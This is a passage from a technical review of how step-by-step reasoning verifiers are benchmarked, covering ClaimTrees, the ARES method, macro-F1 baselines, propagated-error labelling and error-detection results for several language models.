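A threshold chosen on ClaimTrees may be wrong for other data even if the verifier ranks steps well, partly because the best threshold depends on how common errors are. About half the steps in plain ClaimTrees chains are unsound, compared with about one in six in PRMBench. Where errors are rare, even a low false alarm rate produces many wrongly flagged steps for each real error, so a lower threshold may work better.

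The scores can also shift between synthetic problems and ordinary text. A rule such as AZ → SG is either in the problem or not, so an entailment model can give scores close to 0 or 1. Ordinary arguments leave out obvious premises, so a sound step may get 0.6 instead of 1.0. A threshold of 0.7 could work perfectly on the abstract rules but reject many sound steps in ordinary text. You et al. found that their method needed more samples on DeltaBench than on the synthetic chains, and took this as a sign that the entailment model was less certain there.

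Someone using a verifier on new material usually has no labels for choosing a new threshold. A more realistic test would set the threshold on one dataset and apply it unchanged to another. Reporting that score beside the one from a tuned threshold would show whether a verifier ranks steps badly or ranks them well but needs a different threshold.

### Three simple rules

A macro-F1 of 0.50 is hard to interpret without knowing what a crude verifier would score. The scores below for three crude rules are calculated from the definitions and the labels, not taken from published results.

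On data in which half the steps are unsound, a verifier that marks every step sound gets a macro-recall of 0.50, a macro-precision of 0.25 and a macro-F1 of 0.33. One that marks every step unsound gets the same three scores, so these scores cannot be used to tell the two apart.

This rule's macro-F1 is q/(1 + q), where q is the share of steps that are sound. In PRMBench, where about 84% of steps are sound, the rule would score about 0.46 even though it detects no errors. A rise from 0.33 on ClaimTrees to 0.46 on PRMBench can therefore occur without any improvement in error detection.

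The second rule is to flag only the first error, as the program that looks up rules does in a plain ClaimTrees chain. Suppose a chain has s sound steps and u unsound ones.

- For unsound steps, precision is 1 and recall is 1/u, so F1 is 2/(u + 1).
- For sound steps, recall is 1 and precision is s/(s + u − 1), because the rule also accepts u − 1 unsound steps. F1 is 2s/(2s + u − 1).

The macro-F1 is half the sum:

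½ [2/(u + 1) + 2s/(2s + u − 1)]

If the experimenter pools the steps of many chains before calculating F1, the same formula holds with the average values of s and u.

The third rule is to flag the first error and every step after it. This rule makes no mistakes on a straight chain, where every later step depends on the error. The table compares the rules on chains in which half the steps are unsound.

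| Steps in the chain | Mark everything sound | Flag only the first error | Flag everything from the first error on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

### A falling score with unchanged detection

In the middle column, the score drops from 0.52 to 0.38 although the rule finds the injected error in every chain. Longer chains contain more propagated errors, and the rule misses all of them. In the 50-step chain, 24 of the 25 unsound steps are propagated errors. As chains grow, the score approaches 0.33, the score for marking every step sound.

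The drop reflects a real weakness if the goal is to find every unreliable step, but it is not evidence that long chains confuse the verifier. A confused verifier that began to overlook the missing rule itself could produce a similar curve. First-error accuracy would distinguish the two, because it would stay at 100% for the rule but decline for the confused verifier.

Moving the error affects the score even more than adding steps. In a ten-step chain, a verifier that flags only the first error scores 0.20 if the error is at step 2 and 1.00 if it is at step 10, where no steps follow it. Comparing scores across two sets of chains is therefore misleading if their errors tend to occur at different steps.

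### A perfect score without tracking dependencies

On a straight chain, where each step depends on the one before it, a verifier that traces every dependency scores no better than one that rejects every step after an error. Such chains therefore cannot be used to distinguish the two.

On the omelette recipe without cilantro, the third rule has an F1 of 0.86 for the twelve unsound steps but 0 for the four sound ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

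Even here, the order of the steps can hide the habit. Moving chopping the cilantro from first place to fifth, after the four sound steps, raises the rule's macro-F1 from 0.43 through 0.64, 0.79 and 0.91 to 1.00. A test for dependency tracking therefore needs enough sound steps after the first error for mistakes on them to affect the result.

### How the labels decide the winner

In the table of scores, a propagated error counts as unsound. Under local validity, the same error counts as correct, so the only wrong step in a straight chain is the one that uses the missing rule. This reverses the ranking. The results below are for a ten-step chain with the error at step 6.

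| Rule | Macro-F1, soundness labels | Macro-F1, local validity labels | Finds the first error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark everything sound | 0.33 | 0.47 | no |
| Flag only the first error | 0.52 | 1.00 | yes |
| Flag everything from the first error on | 1.00 | 0.52 | yes |

The last two rules swap scores exactly. F1 depends only on the overlap between the flagged steps and the steps labelled wrong, so swapping the two sets doesn't change it. Scoring only the first error makes the two rules tie.

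Researchers can thus make either rule look better by choosing different labels, even if the chains and verdicts stay the same. This matters for You and colleagues' comparison because ClaimTrees uses soundness labels and their method is designed to detect unsoundness. A verifier that judges each step by the lines before it may do so correctly and still get a low score.

### What a test should report

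Reporting results separately for different positions relative to the error is more informative than a single average. For example, the ten-step version of the D8 chain has both the invented step VD → K4 and the missing rule AZ → SG. The table gives the number of correct verdicts for two simple verifiers.

| Group of steps | Steps | Looks up each rule | Flags everything from the first error on |
|---|---|---|---|
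| Sound, before the first error (1–4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Uses a rule that is not in the problem (5, 8) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sound, after the first error (6, 7) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Propagated error (9, 10) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **8** |

Both verifiers find the first error and have an accuracy of 80%, and their macro-F1 scores are close, at 0.76 and 0.80. Only the separate scores for each group of steps show that one misses every propagated error and the other rejects every sound step after the first error. For longer chains, the experimenter could also group the propagated errors by their distance from the first error, to check whether a verifier catches fewer of them as that distance grows.

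When a dataset has several error types, results for each type are just as important. In Chi and Wang's training data, 36% of the errors are misreadings of "exclusive or", and only 2.9% are steps that change a fact by applying a rule whose condition is false. If a test set had the same mix, a verifier could miss every error of the rarer type and lose less than three points of first-error accuracy. Chi and Wang tested models on 100 chains, which at that rate would include about three such errors. A generator can instead make equal numbers of every type, with enough of each to measure the differences.

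A table of results should also include the three simple rules, calculated on the same chains. If a verifier barely beats "flag only the first error", it may be doing little more than looking up rules. The test should also include chains without any error, with a separate figure for how often the verifier accepts the whole chain.

Finally, a prompted model may not return one verdict per step. You et al. report that their judge sometimes gave the wrong number of scores for the claims. Dropping those chains can raise the average if they are mostly long ones, while counting every missing verdict as wrong mixes formatting failures with reasoning failures. Publishing the number of incomplete answers lets readers judge how much either choice affects the result.

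## What verifiers scored on chains with known errors

On ClaimTrees chains of 50 steps, GPT-4o-mini scored a macro-F1 of 0.385 when prompted to judge the whole chain, little better than the 0.33 for marking every step sound. With the same model, Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES), a method from You et al., scored 0.890 by checking one step at a time and discarding the steps that failed.

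### What each verifier compares a step with

You et al. compared ARES with seven other verifiers that used the same language model. The eight verifiers differ mainly in what they compare each step with.

The whole-chain judge scores every step in a single call. Entail-Prev and Entail-Base check each step with a separate call to an entailment model. Entail-Prev supplies the problem and all earlier steps as premises, including any that are wrong, while Entail-Base supplies only the problem.

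The other four are pairwise checks, which compare a step with one statement at a time. Two come from *ROSCOE* and two from *ReCEval*, a similar set of scores that Prasad and colleagues published in 2023. These checks mostly test for contradictions, so a step that merely lacks support can pass. They also cannot combine premises, but every ClaimTrees step depends on two, a symbol and a rule.

DebugML gives each verifier's scores for four steps of the D8 chain. Step 7 uses the missing rule AZ → SG, and step 8 relies on its result.

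| Verifier | Compares each step with | Step 5 (sound) | Step 6 (sound) | Step 7 (first error) | Step 8 (propagated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-chain judge | the problem and the whole chain | accepts | accepts | rejects | **accepts** |
| Entail-Prev | the problem and all earlier steps | accepts | accepts | rejects | **accepts** |
| Entail-Base | the problem | **rejects** | accepts | rejects | rejects |
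| ROSCOE-LI-Self | earlier steps, one at a time | accepts | accepts | **accepts** | **accepts** |
| ROSCOE-LI-Source | statements in the problem, one at a time | **rejects** | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| ReCEval-Intra | the step's own parts | accepts | accepts | **accepts** | **accepts** |
| ReCEval-Inter | the problem and earlier steps, one at a time | **rejects** | accepts | rejects | rejects |
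| ARES | the problem and the steps accepted so far | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |

Bold marks the wrong verdicts. The judge and Entail-Prev detect the missing rule but then accept the step that depends on it. Entail-Base rejects step 5, although H3 follows from the rules. This is probably because the model would have to apply five rules in a single judgement. It then accepts step 6, which requires applying six rules.

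### How ARES scores a chain

A mechanical checker of soundness adds a step to its premises only if the step follows from them. ARES does the same with probabilities, so that a doubtful step counts as a premise some of the time. The procedure has six stages:

1. Choose the number of samples, N.
2. In each sample, decide which base claims to trust. Base claim i joins the premises with probability pᵢ, which the user sets.
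3. Give the entailment model the sample's premises and the next step, and record the probability that it returns.
4. Add the step to that sample's premises with the same probability.
5. Repeat stages 3 and 4 until the end of the chain.
6. Average each step's recorded probabilities over the N samples. This average is the step's score, and a threshold turns it into a verdict.

Suppose the first step of a chain scores 0.8, and the entailment model gives the second step 0.9 if the first is among the premises and 0.1 if it is not. ARES keeps the first step in about 80% of the samples, so the second step's expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Entail-Prev always includes the first step, so it gives the second 0.9. In the D8 chain, step 7 scores 0, so ARES never includes SG among the premises and step 8 also scores 0.

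Formally, let α be a list of zeros and ones that says which earlier claims are among the premises, and let C(α) be the claims it selects. If E is the entailment model, the score of the k-th derived claim is

τₖ = Σ E(C(α), Cₙ₊ₖ) · Pr[α],

where the sum runs over every possible α. For the last step of the D8 chain, which has nine base claims and eight earlier steps, there are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible selections. ARES therefore estimates the sum from samples.

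The probability of a selection of base claims is

Pr[α] = ∏ pᵢ^(αᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ).

The paper by You and colleagues mistakenly prints the exponent αᵢ on both factors. For a single base claim with pᵢ = 0.95, the printed formula gives 0.0475 for including the claim and 1 for leaving it out, instead of 0.95 and 0.05. DebugML has the correct exponents.

The formula for derived claims needs a similar correction. It should multiply the probability by E for each derived claim the sample keeps and by 1 − E for each one it drops. The paper has only the factor E, and DebugML in effect uses 1 instead of 1 − E for a dropped claim. Neither mistake affects the published algorithm, which draws the samples directly.

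### How many samples, and what they guarantee

The number of samples depends on two tolerances: ε, the largest acceptable error in a score, and δ, the acceptable chance that any score in the chain exceeds it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples strays from its expected value, limits the chance of a larger error in one step's score to 2·exp(−2Nε²). For m steps, the chance that at least one score is too far off is at most m times that. Keeping this below δ requires

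N ≥ log(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = δ = 0.1, a 10-step chain needs 265 samples and a 50-step chain needs 346. The bound on DebugML omits the number of steps, m, and gives 150 samples for either chain, but it covers only one step at a time.

The guarantee is that the score ARES estimates by sampling is close to the score its entailment model would give if ARES could try every selection of premises. It does not cover whether the model's answers are correct. If the model answered "yes" to everything, both scores would be 1 for every step, so the guarantee would hold even though every error would pass.

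The bound is also conservative. When You et al. raised ε from 0.1 to 0.4, the number of samples required for a ten-step chain fell from 265 to 17, but macro-F1 changed little. It went from 0.931 to 0.922 on ten-step ClaimTrees chains and from 0.633 to 0.640 on the recipes.

ARES needs more computation than the methods it was compared with. A ten-step chain with 265 samples could require 2,650 answers from the entailment model, whereas the judge processes the chain once. ARES avoids most of that work by reusing an answer whenever the same premises and step recur. On the shortest ClaimTrees chains, this cut the number of answers to about 3% of what it would otherwise have been. The comparison still gives ARES more computation than the judge, so running the judge several times and combining its verdicts would have been a fairer test.

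### Macro-F1 as chains grow longer

The table compares the scores You and colleagues obtained with GPT-4o-mini with those of a crude rule that flags only the first error. The rule's scores are calculated for chains in which half the steps are unsound, close to the share in ClaimTrees. In these runs, ARES accepted every base claim (pᵢ = 1).

| Chain length | ARES | Whole-chain judge | Entail-Prev | Flag only the first error |
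|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.803 | 0.673 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.936 | 0.750 | 0.538 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.978 | 0.586 | 0.440 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.971 | 0.482 | 0.387 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.890 | 0.385 | 0.340 | 0.38 |

Entail-Prev almost matches the crude rule up to 30 steps. This suggests that it finds the injected error and accepts what follows, as it does in the D8 chain. If so, most of its decline comes from the growing number of propagated errors rather than from difficulty with long text.

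The published recall scores allow a more direct check. If a verifier raises no false alarms, its recall on sound steps is 1, so its recall on unsound steps is 2R − 1, where R is the macro-recall. Multiplying this by the average number of unsound steps per chain gives the average number it catches per chain.

| Chain length | Unsound steps per chain | Caught by Entail-Prev | Caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
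| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The published precision scores closely fit the assumption of no false alarms on chains of up to 20 steps but fit it less well on longer chains, so the estimates in the last two rows are rougher. Entail-Prev catches about one unsound step per chain at most lengths, as it would if it flagged only the missing rule. On 50-step chains it catches fewer than one, so it probably overlooks the missing rule in some of them.

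The judge catches between two and three errors per chain on average, even as the chains grow from 10 steps to 30. It may reject the first error and the next step or two, then accept the later wrong steps. Or it may reject every step from the first error onward in a few chains and only the first error in the rest. The averages fit both explanations, and recall at each distance from the first error would be needed to tell them apart.

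Entail-Base's score fell from 0.824 on the shortest chains to 0.499 at 30 steps. It has to rebuild the whole derivation from the rules at every step, which gets harder as the chain grows.

ARES was weakest on the shortest chains, where it beat Entail-Base by only 0.049. On long chains its mistakes can spread, because wrongly dropping a sound step also removes support for the next one. Suppose the entailment model gives a sound step 0.98 when all its premises are present and 0 when one is missing. The tenth step then scores 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82, and the twenty-fifth scores 0.60, although every step is sound. This may partly explain the drop at 50 steps.

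Randomly leaving out base claims has a similar effect. You et al. normally included each base claim with probability 0.95. Including all of them raised macro-F1 from 0.929 to 0.971 on 30-step chains and from 0.867 to 0.890 on 50-step chains.

Another version limited the entailment model to yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. It scored 0.891 on the shortest chains and 0.886 on the longest, close to the 0.873 and 0.890 scored with probabilities. On ClaimTrees, most of the benefit therefore comes from discarding rejected steps, and the probabilities add little. They could matter more in ordinary text, where entailment is less clear-cut.

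### Extra branches and harmless errors

The wide trees offer some evidence that the judge's poor scores on long plain chains don't come from trouble searching a long list of rules. These trees surround a short chain with irrelevant rules. With five starting symbols and branches five levels deep, a problem has about as many rules as a plain chain of 20 to 25 steps. The judge scored 0.881 on these problems and 0.586 on plain chains of 20 steps. The comparison is not exact, because the wide problems also contain far fewer unsound steps.

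You et al. conclude from the wide trees that depth hurts methods other than ARES more than width does. The evidence is mixed. When the branches grew from three levels to five, Entail-Base fell to 0.610 with either three or five starting symbols. The judge fell from 0.875 to 0.796 with three starting symbols but rose from 0.770 to 0.881 with five. Some scores had standard deviations of about 0.2 across cross-validation rounds, so many of these differences could be due to chance. ARES scored highest in all four settings, at 0.880 or above.

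In the test with harmless errors, the chain contains invented steps whose results no later step uses. With one such step, Entail-Prev scored 0.982, compared with 0.673 on plain chains of similar length, and the judge scored 1.000, compared with 0.803. Both verifiers can therefore spot an invented rule in a short chain, and their lower scores on the plain chains come mostly from the steps that inherit the error.

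ARES, Entail-Prev and the judge all scored at least 0.965 on this test with one, two or five invented steps. Entail-Base scored 0.813 with one invented step, and ReCEval-Intra gave every step the same verdict. The claim by You and colleagues that all methods do equally well on this test is therefore true of the first three methods but not of these two.

ARES scored 1.000 on chains with two invented, harmless steps. A verifier that rejected every step after the first error would lose points on these chains, unless the invented steps always came last. The score therefore also suggests that ARES does not do this, which the plain chains cannot show.

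### Scores on the recipes

You et al. ran the same comparison on CaptainCookRecipes and repeated both tests with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025. The table gives macro-F1 scores for five of the eight verifiers.

| Verifier | ClaimTrees, GPT-4o-mini | ClaimTrees, Qwen3-4B | Recipes, GPT-4o-mini | Recipes, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 0.903 | 0.723 | 0.633 | 0.517 |
| Whole-chain judge | 0.628 | 0.502 | 0.530 | 0.366 |
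| Entail-Base | 0.619 | 0.521 | 0.589 | 0.367 |
| Entail-Prev | 0.491 | 0.480 | 0.428 | 0.384 |
| ROSCOE-LI-Self | 0.430 | 0.473 | 0.483 | 0.601 |

With GPT-4o-mini, ARES still came first on the recipes with 0.633, but Entail-Base was only 0.044 behind. Entail-Prev scored 0.428, and marking every step unsound would have scored about 0.36. DebugML's description of Entail-Prev as only slightly worse than ARES therefore fits Entail-Base better. Entail-Prev's macro-recall was 0.468, lower than the 0.50 a verifier gets by giving every step the same verdict.

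In the example of the omelette without cilantro, ARES judged all sixteen steps correctly, which is not typical of its performance on the recipes. Entail-Base got twelve right, as did the two pairwise checks that rejected every step. Entail-Prev got eight right. It rejected chopping the cilantro, adding it to the bowl, beating the mixture and heating the oil, then accepted the remaining eight steps. Each step ends by stating that the cook has completed it, so even a step that Entail-Prev rejected supplies the premise for the next one.

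The judge accepted all sixteen steps, including chopping cilantro, which was not on the ingredient list. It may have assumed that someone making an omelette would have some, or it may not have treated the list as complete. It did better on the D8 chain, where everyday knowledge could not supply the missing rule.

With Qwen3-4B, ARES scored lower on the recipe chains than ROSCOE-LI-Self, which only checks for contradictions between steps. This is surprising because those chains are missing an ingredient but have no contradictory steps. ROSCOE-LI-Self may have benefited from where the unsound steps fall. It compares each step with every earlier one and keeps the strongest sign of a contradiction, so later steps have more chances to raise a false alarm. Later steps are also more often unsound, so false alarms there would raise the score. The same effect could explain why its score on ClaimTrees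 rose from 0.351 at five steps to 0.504 at 50, while the scores of the judge and Entail-Prev fell. Testing ROSCOE-LI-Self on recipes with the steps in a different valid order would show whether position is responsible.

### What depends on the model

You et al. found that Qwen3-4B often accepted the next step whether or not it followed, and they note that ARES can improve only on a model that already judges single steps well. ARES drops a bad step only if the entailment model gives it a low score. If the model accepts the missing rule, ARES adds SG to the premises and step 8 passes, as it does with Entail-Prev.

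On ClaimTrees, using GPT-4o-mini instead of Qwen3-4B raised ARES's score by 0.180, the judge's by 0.126 and Entail-Base's by 0.098, but Entail-Prev's by only 0.011. Entail-Prev gained little because it treats "now I have SG" as a true premise. Step 8 follows from that premise, so even a perfect entailment model would accept the step.

Entail-Base has a different weakness. You et al. fault it for leaving out relevant claims, but in ClaimTrees the problem alone determines whether each step is sound. A model that could follow 50 shuffled rules in one judgement would get every step right without using earlier steps as premises. A strong enough model could also do this when judging the whole chain at once. The low scores of these two verifiers are therefore due to the limits of GPT-4o-mini as well as their design, and ARES's advantage over them could shrink with a more capable model.

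GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and as of October 2026 there appear to be no published ClaimTrees or CaptainCookRecipes scores for later models. The published comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would do as a judge.

### A process reward model on the same chains

You and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model for mathematics. Used in the normal way, it scored 0.594 on ten-step ClaimTrees chains. They then ran the other methods on top of it, using its scores as entailment probabilities. ARES raised the score to 0.733, still well below the 0.936 that ARES reached with GPT-4o-mini.

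The paper presents this as evidence that ARES improves PRMs on chains with propagated errors. But Entail-Prev, which does not filter out bad steps, scored 0.715 with the same PRM. Most of the gain therefore came from querying the PRM differently. Discarding rejected steps added only 0.018, not much more than the standard deviations of about 0.01.

The three approaches scored almost the same on the recipes, with 0.552 for the PRM alone, 0.546 for Entail-Prev and 0.543 for ARES. Since the PRM was trained on mathematics, its scores for cooking steps may be too unreliable for any choice of premises to help.

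### Newer models on corrupted logic chains

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* covers more recent models, though on different data. Chi and Wang tested five models on 100 of their synthetic logic chains, which have seven to ten steps.

| Model | First error found | Steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 60.8% |
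| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 82.5% | 94.1% |

GPT-4o's step judgments were slightly less accurate than coin tosses. Gemini 3.1 found the first error about five times as often as GPT-4o, which is another reason not to extend the GPT-4o-mini results to current models.

Kimi K2.5 judged slightly more steps correctly than DeepSeek-V3.2 but found the first error less than a third as often. This can happen if a model catches many of the later errors but misses the first one or flags a correct step early in the chain. DeepSeek-V3.2 would therefore be the better of the two for repairing a chain.

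The test has only 100 chains, so chance alone could move GPT-5's first-error score by about ten percentage points in either direction. A single run on exactly 100 chains would give a whole percentage, but four of the five first-error scores are not whole. Some chains may have been dropped, or the scores may be averages of several runs.

The labels may also distort the step-by-step scores. In their training data, Chi and Wang marked every step after the first error as wrong. If they labeled the scored chains the same way, a model that tracked dependencies correctly would lose points for accepting later steps that rely only on the given facts. This would not affect the first-error scores.

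### Which kinds of error verifiers miss

Chi and Wang do not break these scores down by error type, although their data contain eleven types. Better evidence on this comes from moral judgements about pictures. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, started with 400 scenarios, each with an image and a short text, and had GPT-4V write a sound chain of reasoning for each. They left some chains intact and edited the others to inject one of three errors:

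- an omission, which leaves out an important premise or step;
- a contradiction, which conflicts with another part of the chain;
- a hallucination, which adds a detail that is not in the image or the text.

Two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues report how often six vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected each kind of error. They also had 800 people each read one chain and judge whether it contained an error.

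| Injected error | Detected by people | Detected by the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the chains that had none. Both groups missed omissions most often. Park and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to notice because, unlike a contradiction or an invented detail, they leave nothing in the text for the reader to point to.

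The models' verdicts on omissions were also less stable. Park and colleagues repeated the check five times on 50 chains of each kind. The verifier identified contradictions in every run and hallucinations in 95.6% of runs, but omissions in only 28.4%. It missed 58% of the omissions in all five runs, so repeating the check would not have caught most of them.

Changing the prompt helped much more. The verifier detected 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one that described the kinds of error, and it wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains in both cases. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90% but also false alarms to 50%. The 30–68% range in the table therefore depends partly on how the prompt was worded. Park and colleagues describe that prompt as generic in one place and as listing the error types in another.

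Some readers may not consider all of the missed omissions errors. People routinely leave out steps they consider obvious, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have accepted incomplete chains for this reason.

The missing rule in ClaimTrees is a different kind of omission, because the chain still cites the rule and a verifier can look it up. So a high score on ClaimTrees is not evidence that a verifier would notice a step missing from the chain itself. The closest match in Chi and Wang's data is the skipped prerequisite, but they don't report separate scores for it.

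## Rule-based problems in which a model makes its own errors

In ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes, a program generates both the problem and the faulty reasoning chain. A program can also generate only the problem and have a language model write the chain. The errors are then natural, and the program can often still label the steps because it has the rules, but the experimenter no longer chooses how many errors there are or where they occur.

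### Turning a model's sentences back into logic

Saparov and He (2022) took this approach with PrOntoQA in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. Their generator links three to ten categories in a chain, such as "every wumpus is an impus" and "every impus is a dumpus". It then places a character in one category, and the question is whether that character has some property. Most of the names are invented, and each proof takes one, three or five deductions.

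A language model receives eight solved examples, then writes a proof for a new problem. The problem generator builds its sentences from a small grammar, and a parser uses the same grammar to turn the model's sentences into logical formulas. A program then checks whether each formula follows from the problem and the steps already proved.

The program sorts each step by whether it is valid, whether it skips a deduction, and whether it helps reach the goal. For example, suppose Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and carnivores are not herbivorous. The goal is to show that Fae is not herbivorous.

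| Type of step | Example | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | From "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is not herbivorous" | yes |
| Non-atomic (skips a deduction) | From "Fae is a cat" straight to "Fae is not herbivorous" | yes |
| Broadly valid (joins two rules into a new one) | "Cats are mammals" | yes |
| Misleading (valid but off the route) | From "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a mammal" | yes |
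| Invalid | "Every carnivore is a cat" | no |

The largest model tested was OpenAI's text-davinci-002 (2022). On five-deduction problems with invented names, 93.2% of its steps followed strictly from earlier ones, 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid. (These shares add to 101.5%, so at least one is slightly off.) When the problem listed its rules in the reverse of the order the proof needed, only about 55% of the proofs were correct. In failed proofs, the first departure from the expected route was most often a misleading step. For smaller models, the first departure was more likely to be an invalid or skipped step.

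### A proof that goes astray before its first error

One published failure shows how such a chain develops. The model is asked whether Alex is hot. It correctly derives that Alex is a dumpus, and the problem states that dumpuses are not hot, so one more deduction would finish the proof. Instead, the model continues as follows, with each conclusion labeled according to the soundness rule.

| Conclusion | Rule the model cites | In the problem? | Label |
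|---|---|---|---|
| Alex is a vumpus | Dumpuses are vumpuses | yes | sound, but misleading |
| Alex is a numpus | Every vumpus is a numpus | yes | sound |
| Alex is a jompus | Numpuses are jompuses | **no** | unsound, first error |
| Alex is a rompus | Jompuses are rompuses | yes | unsound, propagated error |
| Alex is a zumpus | Rompuses are zumpuses | yes | sound, because the problem states it |
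| Alex is feisty | Zumpuses are feisty | yes | sound |

The model then answers "True", which is wrong. It invented a rule after running out of real ones, much as a ClaimTrees chain uses a missing rule. But the model's chain also returns by accident to a fact stated in the problem, so its last two conclusions are sound again.

The move to "vumpus" ruined the proof, but a verifier that checks only soundness should accept it. Tests with missing rules therefore leave out this model's main cause of failure. Pisano and Navigli's planner-based labels are better suited to detecting such steps because they measure progress towards a goal.

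### Bracket sequences

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, by Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 reasoning chains written by Google's PaLM 2. The chains cover five tasks, and people labelled the chains for four of them. In the fifth, Dyck languages, a model must close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. PaLM 2's wording varied so little on this task that a program could do most of the labelling.

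The program generates the steps of a correct solution in the format of the prompt's examples. It uses pattern matching to check that the model's step has the same format, then marks the step as wrong if the symbols differ. It allows small variations, such as quotation marks around the symbols. As in PRM800K, the labels stop at the first error.

Of the 986 bracket chains, 650 contain a mistake but only 504 end in a wrong answer. So at least 146 of the 482 chains with a correct answer (30%) contain a mistake.

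In 2023, GPT-4 as a verifier correctly located the first error, or correctly reported none, in only 17.1% of these chains when it judged a whole chain at once. Asking about one step at a time raised this to 44.3%, on a smaller sample. Newer models do much better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report 88.7% for OpenAI's o3 and 73.5% for its open model gpt-oss-120b. They compare these scores with GPT-4's 17.1% rather than its 44.3%, which makes the improvement look larger.

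Training a model to reason before it answers probably accounts for part of the gain. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 38.1% in its "thinking" version and 15.2% in its ordinary one. However, o3 reached only 64.3% on chains about sorting words, so not every task is close to solved.

### Boolean and arithmetic expressions

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) generated expressions with three to ten operators for *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. Some combine "True" and "False" with "and", "or" and "not", while others combine single-digit numbers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct evaluated the expressions step by step.

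A simple parser could in principle check each calculation. In practice, Zhao and colleagues used two checks and kept a label only if both agreed:

1. After each step, they asked the model to write out what remained of the expression. A program then compared its value with that of the original. If the model reduces (3 + 5) × 2 to 8 × 2, both equal 16 and the step passes.
2. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether the step was correct.

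The first check misses errors that leave the value unchanged. This is a bigger problem for Boolean expressions, which have only two possible values. For example, rewriting "False or True" as "True or True" is a mistake, but both expressions are true.

Zhao and colleagues also had people label about 700 steps. Two people agreed on 87.3% of the labels, and people agreed with the larger model on 84.1%. Zhao and colleagues cut every chain off after its first error because most disagreements concerned later steps. The dataset therefore has no labelled propagated errors.

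The dataset also has few errors of any kind. Only 0.2% of the 126,624 Boolean steps and 1.2% of the 155,434 arithmetic steps are labelled wrong, which is roughly 250 and 1,900 errors, with at most one per chain. But the model's final-answer accuracy implies about 3,900 wrong Boolean answers and 9,250 wrong arithmetic ones. Requiring the two checks to agree seems to have removed most of the errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement was more likely to remove ambiguous errors, so the remaining ones may be easier to detect than the model's errors in general.

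### Trying a detector on another kind of problem

Zhao and colleagues used the data to test Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which examines the model's internal computation instead of the text it generates. CRV replaces part of each layer with a transcoder, a substitute whose activity is easier to interpret. It then traces which internal features influenced a step and represents them as a graph. A classifier learns to recognise wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as the number of active features and how strongly they are connected.

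The table gives the AUROC, which is the percentage chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems written by people.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
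| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| No training (best baseline) | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The baselines in the last row use only the model's output scores or internal states. When a detector was trained on one kind of problem and tested on another, it beat the best baseline only once, after training on arithmetic and testing on Boolean expressions. Detectors trained on Boolean expressions did worse than guessing on word problems, and so did detectors trained on word problems and tested on Boolean expressions. Training on all three kinds restored most of the performance on arithmetic and word problems, but the Boolean score was still more than ten points below that of the detector trained only on Boolean expressions.

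Even the best result would produce many false alarms in use. When CRV catches 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also flags 37% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps with 12 errors, it would catch about 11 of the errors and wrongly flag about 366 correct steps.

Tyen and colleagues had more success with a detector that reads the text. They trained a small PaLM 2 model on four of their five tasks and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each task. On four of the five tasks, it found mistakes better than a much larger PaLM 2 model that was given a prompt. On the bracket chains, it scored 33.6% and the larger model scored 11.0%. But on logical deduction it scored 6.0%, slightly below the larger model's 6.7%, and Tyen and colleagues considered its accuracy too low to guide corrections.

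### Injected and natural errors from the same sources

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, by Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), tests one method on both injected and natural errors. The problems for both conditions come from PrOntoQA and from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, but Kim and colleagues do not state that the two conditions use identical problems.

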